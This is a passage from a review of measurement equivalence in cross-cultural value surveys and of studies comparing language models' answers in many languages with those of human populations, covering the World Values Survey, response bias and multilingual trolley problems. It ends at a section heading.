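Eight methodologists, including Meuleman and Żółtak, replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that Welzel's team had ignored methods designed for such data. These methods treat an answer as a sign that a person's view has passed some threshold, not as an exact quantity. In the example above, they would show that the two answers are as closely related as they could be. Sokolov had already used a method of this kind for nine of the 12 questions, so the arithmetic of closed scales probably can't fully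 explain why the index failed. But when only a few people in a country accept abortion, any method has little information to work with.

Meuleman and colleagues' most important objection is that Welzel's alternative test is circular. Correlating country scores with, say, economic development makes sense only if the scores are already comparable. If people in poorer countries tended to agree with whatever an interviewer read out, any value measured by agreement would correlate with poverty, and this link would look like confirmation of a theory. They also complain that Welzel's team gave too little reason for calling the measure formative.

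Three of the eight had made concessions in earlier work. Sokolov cites arguments by Bart Meuleman and Daniel Oberski that a lack of equivalence often does not change the practical conclusions. Eldad Davidov had written that the test can fail even when people understand the questions the same way.

Fischer, Poortinga and colleagues take a similar position in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. They agree that applying the usual test to unsuitable data can mislead, but argue that results can fit a theory and still be biased. Their evidence comes from research on intelligence and response styles, two simulations and the "choice" questions, which give reason to doubt even the best part of the index. Welzel and two colleagues replied to both groups in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof and another illustration of the effect of closed scales. The proof strengthens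 the case that a failed test can be an artefact, but it doesn't address the charge of circularity.

The argument has since moved into psychology. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *The Mismeasure of Culture*, point out that methodologists developed these tests to select individuals fairly, for instance in school admissions. An admissions test should not depend on an applicant's culture, but a study of culture would have nothing left to study if it removed every effect of culture. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on that article, agrees that equivalence alone should not decide whether a comparison may go ahead, but doubts that correlations with outside indices can settle the matter. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, also regards equivalence as valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of average scores.

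The critics' case is stronger when someone uses exact country scores as a target for a model, because a half-point error in the target becomes a half-point error in the result. Welzel has the stronger case against anyone who takes a failed test as proof that a concept doesn't carry over. Neither kind of statistic shows what respondents had in mind. Sokolov made much the same point in 2021 and added that even scalar equivalence may not guarantee a common understanding. He recommended supplementing the tests with cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a question.

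### Schwartz's questionnaire in Europe

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's value questionnaire has a better record. Each question describes a person and something that matters to them, and respondents say how much they are like that person. The European Social Survey uses a 21-question version to measure ten basic values.

This version also had problems with equivalence at first. Schwartz responded with a refined questionnaire that distinguishes 19 narrower values, and later studies found approximate equivalence across European countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) uses the European Social Survey to compare ten language models with Europeans, and cites two studies that found metric equivalence for the survey's 21 portraits. Metric equivalence supports comparing how values relate to age or to each other, but not comparing countries' average scores.

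Part of the advantage may come from a correction that Schwartz recommends. People differ in how readily they say that a portrait is like them, so researchers subtract each person's average over all the portraits from each of their scores. If everyone in a country rates every portrait half a point higher, the correction removes the difference. It can't fix the error from a single badly translated portrait. A corrected score also shows only how important security is to someone compared with their other values, not how important it is in absolute terms.

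Europe is also an easier test than the whole world, because its countries share more history and have similar institutions. That can't be the only reason for the better record, since the emancipative values index had different loading patterns even among Western zones. Still, success in Europe doesn't show that the questionnaire would work equally well in Mandarin or Igbo.

### What people count as "democracy"

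When a questionnaire fails the strict tests, researchers have several ways to save part of the comparison. Sokolov tried them on democracy, which most people approve of but don't all understand the same way. Respondents in 60 countries had rated, from 1 to 10, how essential various things are to democracy. Three were liberal features: free elections, civil rights that protect people from the state, and equal rights for women. Three others were authoritarian: religious authorities interpreting the laws, the army taking over from an incompetent government, and people obeying their rulers.

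Average ratings of the liberal features ranged from 6.5 in Lebanon to 9.2 in Sweden. Ratings of the authoritarian features ranged from 2.3 in Germany to 7.2 in Pakistan. The liberal features were rated at least as high as the authoritarian ones in every country, so people largely agree that the liberal features belong to democracy but disagree much more about whether the authoritarian ones do. The ratings for obedience are the hardest to interpret, because no democracy could survive if its citizens ignored the government's decisions.

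One remedy is partial equivalence. If at least half the questions about a value have the same loadings and intercepts in every country, researchers can let the loadings and intercepts of the others vary by country. In the divorce example, they could use two sound questions to detect that the third has an intercept half a point too high. This works only if researchers can tell which questions are sound. If two of the three translations were too mild by the same amount, the correct one would look wrong. For the three liberal features of democracy, Sokolov found contradictory evidence of partial metric equivalence and could not establish partial scalar equivalence.

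Approximate equivalence instead lets every loading and intercept vary a little between countries. Researchers choose a variance in advance to reflect how far they expect each one to differ from the average across countries. With a variance of 0.01, for example, they expect 95% of the deviations to be within about 0.2 of zero. Early work suggested that variances up to 0.05 were harmless, but later simulations suggested a limit of 0.005 to 0.01 for ranking countries accurately. The data on democracy fitted best with a variance of 0.1, the largest that Sokolov tried. This allows deviations of about 0.6, more than the half point that misled the researcher in the divorce example.

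A third method, alignment, gives every country its own loadings and intercepts, then searches for country averages that make as many of these as possible nearly equal, while tolerating some large exceptions. For the liberal features, at most 22% of countries had a clearly deviant loading on any one question, but between 37% and 55% had a clearly deviant intercept. Although that seems far too many, the method's estimates correlated above 0.98 with the countries' true averages when Sokolov tested it on artificial data generated from the estimated model.

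Sokolov concludes that the averages are roughly comparable, and that people under very different political systems share a similar understanding of what is essential to democracy. The first conclusion is better supported, although the simulation assumed the estimated model was correct, so it shows only that alignment works if the model is right. The alignment averages also agreed considerably less well with those from the approximate method. The second conclusion covers only the three liberal features.

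The authoritarian features failed even the configural test, but Sokolov defends them as a formative measure. A religious person may think that clerics should interpret the laws in a democracy without thinking that the army should ever take over, so there is no reason to expect the two answers to correlate. The answers also have different sources, since belief in a role for religious authorities was strongest in religious countries, while belief in a role for the army was most closely linked to political repression. Sokolov's defence is partly a concession to Welzel, whose similar defence of emancipative values Sokolov still rejects.

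### Anchoring vignettes

The political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2004. Respondents judge their own situation and also one or more short descriptions of imaginary cases, called anchoring vignettes. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in their ratings show how they use the scale.

Suppose a survey asks people how democratic their country is, from 1 to 10. People in country A answer 7 on average, and people in country B answer 5. The survey also describes an imaginary country with free elections but a censored press. People in A give it 8, and people in B give it 4. By the raw scores, people in A consider their country more democratic than people in B consider theirs. But people in A rate their own country below the imaginary one, and people in B rate theirs above it, so using the imaginary country as a common reference point reverses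 the order.

The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that people judge the imaginary country by the same standard as their own, which a patriotic or frightened respondent may not do. The second is that they all understand the description in the same way, which still depends on translation. This should be less of a problem than translating "democracy", because a description such as "the government decides what newspapers may print" is concrete.

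Several vignettes together could reveal differences in meaning as well as in how people use a scale. If people in country A rank a country with elections as more democratic than one where clerics interpret the laws, and people in country B rank them the other way round, no shift or stretch of the scale can make their answers match. The two groups mean different things by "democracy". A model could rank the same descriptions in each language, and researchers could compare its order with the order that speakers give without relying on any intercept.

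### Predicting answers from the English wording

Most of these tests compare countries, but *Assessing the measurement invariance of Free Will and Determinism Plus scale* compares languages, using a questionnaire about free will in English, Chinese, Japanese and French. The questions formed the same four groups in all four languages, which is a fairly good sign for such an abstract topic. Beyond that, the researchers found only weak partial equivalence between Chinese and English, and none between French and English. Only one of the two Japanese samples was partly equivalent to the English one. Language alone can't explain that difference, so researchers should be wary of attributing a single failed test to a language.

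A line of research led by Jan Ketil Arnulf points to much greater similarity between languages. In *Measuring the menu, not the food*, Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon (2024) review studies that use only the text of survey questions to predict how people will answer them. These studies use latent semantic analysis, an older method related to word embeddings that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. For example, it gives "The lawn is wet" a similarity of 0.80 with "It is raining" and 0.44 with "The sun is shining". Someone who agrees that it is raining will probably also agree that the lawn is wet, so the similarities resemble the correlations one would find in a survey of gardeners.

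One study applied this method to a widely used questionnaire about leadership at work. The algorithm had only the English questions, while the respondents were Norwegians who answered in Norwegian. It predicted about 80% to 90% of the pattern in their answers, depending on the statistical assumptions. A later study included people from China, Pakistan, India, Germany and Norway, as well as native English speakers. Half of the non-native speakers answered in English and half in their mother tongue. The algorithm, again working only from English, predicted the answers given in English almost perfectly and those in other languages slightly less well.

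One can read this as evidence that meaning is largely shared across languages. If the relations between English sentences predict how Chinese speakers answer in Chinese, the Chinese sentences must be related in much the same way. Arnulf and colleagues hold this view and attribute the slightly poorer predictions in other languages to imprecise translation. Chinese and Pakistani respondents who answered in English were as predictable as anyone else, so their culture didn't seem to matter.

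The other reading is that the survey results mostly reflect the wording of the questions. Arnulf and colleagues defend this claim too, which is why their title contrasts the menu with the food. If two questions nearly paraphrase each other, people who agree with one will agree with the other in any language, whatever their boss is like. A competent translation preserves the paraphrase, so it also preserves the correlation. The result would then reveal little about leadership in China or how Chinese speakers think of it.

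The two readings are compatible, and both are probably right about this questionnaire, but neither supports a broad claim that value concepts carry over. The algorithm predicts which answers correlate, not how high they are, so its success is at best evidence of similar loadings and tells us nothing about intercepts. Leadership at work is also a narrow topic, and international business has spread its vocabulary widely. The emancipative values index is a harder case because its questions are not paraphrases of each other. "Imagination is a desirable quality in a child" does not imply that people should have more say at work, so culture has more room to influence whether the two answers correlate.

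The experiment also doesn't rule out real differences in meaning between the languages. A Chinese person who answers in English may use the English words as English speakers do, since people who can complete a survey in English have usually had a lot of practice using them that way. When similar people's answers are less predictable in Chinese, the cause could be a careless translation, or a careful translation into a word that Chinese speakers use differently from its English counterpart, such as *bu daode*.

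Researchers could separate these explanations by running the algorithm on the emancipative values questions twice for each country, once with the English text and once with the translation. If the translated text predicted the country's answers better, people there would be responding to meanings that the English lacks. If neither text predicted the answers well, the pattern would have to come from something other than the wording, such as religion or family life. The leadership studies also set a minimum standard for language models. A model should predict Mandarin speakers' answers better than an algorithm given only the English questionnaire before anyone concludes that it captures how those speakers relate their values.

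## World Values Survey questions put to models in many languages

A model asked in Danish whether abortion can ever be justified might answer as Danes tend to, or it might give the same answer it would give in English. The World Values Survey makes this fairly easy to test because it provides both translated questions and people's answers to them. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the survey's organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first language. The latest wave has more than 50 translations and covers 66 countries and regions, with over 1,000 completed questionnaires from each.

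*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) reports that a model questioned in Russian answered more like Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than like Russians. Its answers moved closer to those of Russians when it was told to answer as they would. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that five models questioned in English gave answers closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

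### From an answer to a distance

Researchers usually put a survey question to a model, record the option it picks, and compare that with the answers of people interviewed in the same language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using 101 questions and 13 combinations of language and country, including Arabic in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco.

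Call the model's answer to the plain English question *B*, its answer to a changed prompt *R*, and the distribution of human answers *H*. Each distance *d* runs from 0 to 1. The gain in alignment is the gap before the change minus the gap after it:

gain = d(B, H) − d(R, H).

The researchers also record the shift, d(R, B), which is how far the model's answer moved.

When the options have an order, *d* is the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average distance between people's answers and the model's. Suppose a question has five options, spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and 60% of Danes choose the first, 20% the second and 20% the third. If the model chooses the second, 80% of Danes are one step (0.25) away and the rest gave the same answer, so the distance is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20.

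A distance of zero is impossible when people disagree, because the model gives only one answer. If a population spreads evenly over the five options, the middle option is on average 0.30 from people's answers, and either end is 0.50 away. A randomly chosen member of the population is on average 0.40 from the others. A model that always picks the middle option can therefore seem closer to a divided population than its members are to each other. The average distances in this study after a changed prompt, between 0.27 and 0.35, are hard to judge without the average distance between people's own answers.

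The gain is easier to interpret because it can't be larger than the shift. Comparing the two shows how much of the movement was, on balance, towards the people in question.

### Does better Danish bring a model closer to Danes?

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether a model matches the values of a language's speakers better as it improves in that language, using English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They chose Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country, so a prompt in either language is a fairly clear hint about where the user lives.

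In each prompt, the researchers told the model to imagine surveying a group of people about a topic and to report their replies, not its own opinion. They didn't say where the people lived. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imagined reply as for or against, and the share in favour is the topic's "value polarity score". The researchers calculated the same score for real people from the combined World Values Survey and European Values Study, which covers 92 countries. A model's alignment with a population is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores across topics.

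Rystrøm and colleagues collected 300 responses for each model and language, of which between 111 and 299 were usable. They tested whether alignment rose with a model's scores on standard language benchmarks. For Google's Gemma models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters, alignment rose with those scores in all four languages. For three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, it rose in English (a slope of 0.11), fell in Dutch (−0.19), and showed no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese. The published version adds a third family, OLMo, whose results were also inconsistent.

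The researchers suggest that a weak model may match local values better as it learns to understand the question and follow the instructions, but that further skill beyond that threshold may help little. This is plausible, but each OpenAI slope rests on only three models, so the negative result in Dutch deserves little weight.

The models' best alignment scores were around 0.4, much lower than the correlations between most pairs of countries in the survey, which were between 0.7 and 0.95. Americans' answers would probably be a better guide to what Danes think than the answers of any of these models in Danish.

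Part of the shortfall is noise. Two resampled sets of human answers correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, while a model's scores from differently worded prompts about the same topics agreed less well. If a model's scores had a reliability of 0.4 and the human scores 0.8, Spearman's correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.4 to about 0.71. Given this noise, it is unsurprising that a model's consistency predicted its alignment much better than its language skill did.

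The models leaned towards the United States more in some languages than in others. In Dutch, five of the six Gemma and OpenAI models matched Americans better than they matched Dutch speakers. Three did so in Danish, and none in Portuguese. In English, where the comparison was with other English-speaking countries, all six leaned towards the United States, much as Llama's word associations did.

### Prompt language or a named country

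In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) compared the effects of prompt language and cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer from a particular cultural perspective. They put 63 questions to ten models in 11 languages, with and without that instruction. The questions came from the World Values Survey and the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Geert Hofstede.

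Asking in a country's language and naming its culture both changed the models' answers and could bring them closer to those of people there, but naming the culture helped more. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. Neither method overcame the models' general leaning towards the answers given in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, regardless of where the developer was based.

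Japan's place in this group is surprising because Luther and Brown found it difficult to match even when the prompt named it. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive answers on some, such as social tolerance. If Japanese respondents also favour the middle of the scale, the match could come from a shared tendency to choose neutral answers rather than from shared values.

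Wedgwood and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt, all in the language of the country being studied. One contained only the question. Another said that the user came from that country, a third told the model to answer as a person from there, and the fourth asked it to predict such a person's answer. The table shows the average gain over asking only the question in English.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
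|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language made three of the four models match the speakers' answers slightly less well. GPT-5.4's answers shifted by 0.137 on average, but slightly more of that movement was away from the speakers' answers than towards them. When GPT-5.4 had to predict a person's answer, the shift was 0.261 and the match improved by 0.073, a little over a quarter of the shift.

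The gains were largest on questions about religion, gender roles and the material side of work, and small on questions about trust in institutions and democracy. Jordan had the largest gain from the prediction prompt in three of the four models. Gemini's figures are less certain than they look, because it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts.

The first column shows whether a model's default answers match those of, for example, Jordanians, while the last measures the model's knowledge of them. The gap between the two fits the results of *The Culture Within*.

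*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) used the World Values Survey and the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) to compare models with people. The models leaned towards American answers. Using models from Chinese developers, giving them a Chinese identity or presenting everything in Chinese reduced this tendency only slightly.

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) reports that Claude's default positions are even harder to shift. Pourdavood put 55 World Values Survey questions to a Claude Sonnet model, both directly and as requests for advice, and compared the answers with data from 90 countries. Claude's answers were closest to those of northern European and English-speaking countries. When users mentioned their cultural background, Claude changed how it presented its answers, but the effect on its positions was close to zero for all 12 countries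 tested. This agrees with Claude's small gains in the table.

On most of the questions, Claude's position also lay outside the range of all the surveyed populations. If the comparison is with national averages, this is less unusual than it sounds, because an average of many people's answers is almost never at the end of a scale. A single Swede who answers 10 out of 10 would also fall outside the range.

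If naming a country improves a model's answers, that doesn't prove the model has much information about the people there. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), which uses the European Social Survey, argues that a country's name calls up a general assumption about the place. Earlier research on national character found similar assumptions in people, who agree with each other about what a nationality is like even where this differs from the average traits its members report. Such an assumption can raise a model's average score while making its answers to particular questions worse, and on some questions the model in the 2026 study ranked countries in reverse order.

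### Variation that doesn't follow the countries

These averages don't show whether a model's answers differ between languages in the way people's answers differ between countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They asked it how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), using the surveys' own wording in each language. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. For countries with several languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of interviews held in each language.

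The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but languages from the same family did not clearly group together. Its answers matched those of real populations best for English-speaking and western European countries.

Vicario and colleagues then calculated how far apart every two countries are, using the root mean square of the differences between their answers:

distance = √(average of (xᵢ − yᵢ)²),

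where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two countries' average answers to question *i*. They did this once with the human data and once with the model's answers. In the model's version, Western countries were closer to the rest of the world than they really are, while distances within the Western and non-Western groups stayed about the same or grew slightly.

Random error may explain the slight growth in the small distances, because when two countries agree almost perfectly, any error in the model's answers makes them look further apart. But error would also increase the larger distances, so it can't explain why the distances between Western and other countries shrank.

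The prompts never named a country, so the model gives identical answers for any two countries whose interviews were all in the same language. This method therefore could not reproduce a difference between Mexico and Argentina, even with a perfect model of Spanish speakers.

The pattern depended on the type of act:

- **Dishonesty towards the state or public services**, such as taking bribes, cheating on taxes or avoiding a bus fare. The model condemned these almost absolutely in every language, more strongly than people do, and varied very little.
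- **Personal and medical choices**, such as divorce, abortion, homosexuality and euthanasia. The answers clustered around the values typical of Western countries.
- **Public and social order**, which includes the death penalty, suicide and prostitution. The model found these acts more acceptable than people outside the West do, while its errors for Western countries went in both directions.
- **Political violence**. The model was generally more permissive than people, and its answers varied more between countries than theirs did.

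The description of the second group is puzzling. Vicario and colleagues say the model is more restrictive than people in non-Western countries, but people there are usually less accepting of abortion and homosexuality, so answers near the Western range ought to be more permissive. The clustering seems clearer than the direction of the error.

Differences between languages also depend on the question. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, ask whether a multilingual model resembles a polyglot, who has the same opinions in every language, or a multitude of monolingual speakers. They tested over thirty open-weight models on European Values Study questions that human translators had put into eight languages. For each question, they combined all 120 orders of the five options with different labels and final characters, giving 5,760 prompts across the eight languages.

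Only seven models were consistent enough for the full set of 24 questions. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer 59% of the time on average, or 77% when the researchers counted only "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". The models agreed almost completely across languages on some questions, but on others even the consistent models gave answers that depended on the language. A study with only a few questions could easily find either pattern.

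Models' political opinions seem to be more consistent across languages, at least within the West. When multilingual models judged statements from voting advice websites in five Western languages, their answers rarely differed significantly between languages. Training the models towards the left or the right with only English examples shifted their opinions almost equally in all five. The training transferred the models' own opinions across languages, not their agreement with the people who speak each language.

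### Country and social position

A country average also hides who within the country a model agrees with. Wightman and colleagues compared ten models with 50,116 respondents from 29 European countries and Israel. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4, and answered only in English. For each person and question, the alignment score is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options,

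so a difference of two points on a ten-point scale gives 0.8. The average scores ranged from about 0.61 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7.

The models agreed more with richer and better-educated people, and with people in western Europe. Country explained about as much of the variation in individual scores as 15 social characteristics together, including income, education, occupation and religion. Country and social characteristics combined explained considerably more than either did alone, and the differences between countries were not simply due to their social make-up. A model could therefore match graduates well in both Denmark and Portugal without matching farm workers in either country. Testing it in Danish and Portuguese would not reveal this unless the researchers also divided the human sample by social group.

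### What the scores may be measuring instead

All of these studies assume that a model's answer reflects something like a value. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how much of it might be chance or a reaction to the wording. They put ten value questions to 12 models in English, repeating one wording with ten random seeds and also trying 30 wordings that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question, they calculated

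noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Here σ_seed, σ_prompt and σ_culture are the standard deviations of the answers across seeds, of the answers across wordings, and of the models' average answers. If a model's answers vary by 0.5 points across seeds and 1.0 across wordings, while the models' averages vary by 1.2, the ratio is 1.25, which means the noise is larger than the differences one hopes to detect.

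The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%). GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions. Researchers often use these questions to place models on a map of the world's cultures, whose axes run from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on this map, a distance comparable to that between countries.

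Refusals were another problem because they biased the comparison by leaving out some of the questions on which cultures differ most. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion in every wording, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the question about national pride.

However, "cultural signal" is a misleading name for σ_culture, which only measures how much the models differ from each other. If all 12 models answered close to 10 on homosexuality, slight variation between wordings would be enough to fail the test, even though every model would be far from a country that averages 2. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25 of 29 alternative wordings of that question produced a different answer from the reference wording, but the standard deviation was only 1.23 points on a ten-point scale. That is too much variation to rank Claude against a similar model, but small enough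 to distinguish Sweden from Jordan.

Response bias is a more serious problem, because repeating the question doesn't remove it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe an answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

The midpoint of the scale is *m*, the trait the question is meant to measure is *θ*, and *ε* is random error. The sign *k* is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reversed one. The bias *b* is a tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of the statement's content. Suppose a model is exactly average in anxiety (*θ* = 3 on a scale from 1 to 5) but has a bias of 1. It answers 4 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A questionnaire with only the first kind of statement would make it look anxious, while a balanced one would give it the correct score of 3.

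Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-statement personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had answered. People who scored high on ordinary statements tended to score low on reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 across the five traits. For models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Response bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of those between models. The bias was weaker in more capable models but didn't disappear.

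These figures describe personality differences between models, so they don't show that 80% of the difference between a model's Danish and English answers is bias. Bias takes up such a large share partly because the models' underlying traits differed so little. But many value questions are just as vulnerable to bias. In the emancipative values index, agreeing with any of the three equality statements means favouring men, so a model that tends to agree will look hostile to women's equality. If it agrees more readily in one language than in another, researchers may mistake this for a cultural difference.

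Translation can shift scores as well. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave six models psychological questionnaires in English and seven other languages. On 43 of the 112 subscales, scores differed from the English ones by 5% to 20% of the maximum. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about how much a person's self-worth depends on God's love. It might reflect a cultural difference that a good model should reproduce, or it might come from the translation. Finding out which requires Arabic speakers' answers to the same questions.

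*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), citing work by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, describes a separate problem with Hofstede's questionnaire. The formula for each cultural dimension includes a constant that the researcher chooses. If a model scores 40 before the constant is added and a country's published score is 60, the gap is 20 with a constant of 0 and disappears with a constant of 20. The distance between a model and a country is therefore undefined. The constant cancels out when a model's scores in two languages are compared, so the scores can show that the model's answers changed between languages, but not whether they match a country's.

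### Why the usual equivalence tests don't work

In surveys of people, researchers would check for such problems by testing for measurement equivalence. These tests estimate each question's loading from how answers vary together across respondents, such as whether people who accept divorce also tend to accept abortion.

A single model doesn't provide such differences. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 repetitions to 77% of Wightman and colleagues' questions, and a constant answer has no correlation with anything. DeepSeek-V4 was that consistent on only 15% of them, but its variation doesn't produce meaningful correlations either. When every question starts a new conversation, the seventh answer about divorce has no connection with the seventh answer about abortion, so any correlation between the two sets of answers is accidental.

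The intercepts are no easier to find. If a model averages 7 on divorce in Danish and 6 in English, it may be more tolerant in Danish, or the Danish wording may produce higher ratings. Repeating the question more times can't show which explanation is right. Treating the repetitions as separate respondents also makes a result look far more certain than it is. In *GYROval*, a benchmark by Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), treating 30 answers to each of 225 test items as 6,750 independent observations would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

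One solution is to treat each model as a respondent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) collected over 250,000 answers but weighted them so that each of the 25 models counted once. With enough models, researchers could test whether a questionnaire has the same structure in Danish and English. But 25 is a small sample, models from the same developer resemble each other, and the result would describe models as a group, not any one of them.

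Another solution is to give one model many personas. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer questionnaires about work using the profiles of 263 real Lithuanian employees. The models reproduced the direction of most relationships in the human data, but each simulated employee's answers varied too little from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for real employees. On overall similarity to the human data, the best model scored 0.81, a statistical method that used other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89.

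Personas therefore create the variation that an equivalence test needs, but that variation comes from how the model represents the differences between managers and other employees. If it represents them the same way in both languages, the questionnaire could pass the test even if Lithuanian and English speakers understood it differently. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also found that the models' answers in the two languages correlated at 0.89 and differed by 0.26 points on average. The study had no English-speaking employees, so there is no way to tell whether that difference was an error.

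### Which results survive

Averaging over many wordings is a good way to reduce noise. If the wordings are a fair sample, an average over 30 of them has less than a fifth of the error of a single answer. The ratio that Nguyen and Ahmad calculate describes a single use of a question, so it is most damaging to studies that ask each question only once.

Didenko and colleagues designed their benchmark, *GYROval*, to keep the ranking of models stable when the wording changes. It has 224 scenarios, each with two legitimate choices, such as one that favours obedience and one that favours autonomy. Twenty models answered in English, and 11 of them also answered in Russian. Scores sometimes moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed similar across languages, topics, temperatures and roles, such as adviser or judge.

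The order of the answer options could explain why the models' ranking stayed stable across languages. The researchers always presented the options in the same order. An automatic check could classify the options in 141 items, and in 129 of these the second option was the one that raised a model's score. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore score high in both English and Russian. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but its details are missing from the records, and the team plans to repeat part of the test with the order reversed. The benchmark also has no human answers, so it can't show whether any model's answers were closer to Russians' answers when it was asked in Russian.

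The evidence for the Western default is much stronger. Nguyen and Ahmad found it again despite the noise, since all ten models they could place on the map fell in the self-expressive half. Wightman and colleagues found a similar leaning with a different survey and newer models, and *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found it with a questionnaire about morality. A problem with one set of questions could not explain all these results. A model's exact position on the map, or the ranking of two models with similar scores, is much less reliable.

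A poor translation or a habit of choosing high numbers is also unlikely to explain the advantage of naming a country. Wedgwood and colleagues used the same questions in the same language for all four prompts, so either problem would affect every column of the table. The habit could still interact with the prompt, but to produce the advantage, it would have to happen to bring the answers closer to those of 13 different populations.

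The finding that prompt language has little effect is somewhat less certain, because a faulty translation could cancel out a real gain. Noise alone is unlikely to explain it, since the same models showed clear gains when the prompt named a country. Vicario and colleagues' results also make it unlikely that the model simply tends to pick low or high numbers. That would have pushed its answers in the same direction, but on the same scale from 1 to 10, it was too strict about bribes and too lenient about political violence.

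Even a reliable answer may not show how a model behaves. Contreras compared the 25 models' descriptions of themselves with people's ratings of their responses, and found an average correlation of only 0.09 over five traits, including caution and deference. Human raters and AI judges agreed with each other at 0.51, so unreliable ratings do not explain the gap. The gap could be smaller for moral or political values, which were not among the traits. Still, a model that answers a questionnaire as Danes do may not judge a real case, or advise a Danish user, as Danes would.

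## Moral dilemmas put to models in different languages

People are more likely to describe what happened and ask a model who was in the wrong than to ask it how justifiable lying is on a scale from 1 to 10. Moral dilemmas are therefore closer to ordinary use than survey questions are. When researchers put the same dilemmas to models in several languages, the verdicts often change, but the model may have misread the story or reacted to the wording instead of adopting the morality of the language's speakers.

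### Trolley problems in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of 19 models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, with people's answers to a variant of the trolley problem. In each case, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must hit one of two groups, which differ in species (people or pets), number, gender, age, fitness or social status. The team translated 460 such cases into 107 languages with Google Translate. The human answers, which covered 130 countries, came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment with about 40 million responses.

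For each of the six contrasts, let *h* be the share of cases in which people save a given side, such as the young, and *m* the share in which the model does. Then

misalignment = √(sum of (h − m)² over the six contrasts),

which runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama, scored below 0.6 overall. For most models, the score had no clear relationship with how many people speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B, the best model, scored 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

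This result may not be as good for small languages as it looks, because the measure gives indecisive models better scores. Suppose that 60% of people favour the same side in each contrast. A model that always agrees with the majority scores 0.4 × √6, or about 0.98. A model that flips a coin scores 0.1 × √6, or about 0.24, and this lower score makes it look far better aligned. A model that barely understood Luxembourgish could therefore do well by answering almost at random. In one group of languages, including Georgian and Maltese, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes saved animals over people, which it never did in the other languages. This might reflect local values, but occasional misreadings would have the same effect.

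Jin and colleagues had only one set of English answers to compare with both Britain and the United States, as in the survey studies that changed only the prompt language.

Later researchers tested newer models on everyday conflicts, using dilemmas that speakers of each language had written and judged. This meant giving up the earlier comparison with 130 countries.

### Dilemmas from native speakers

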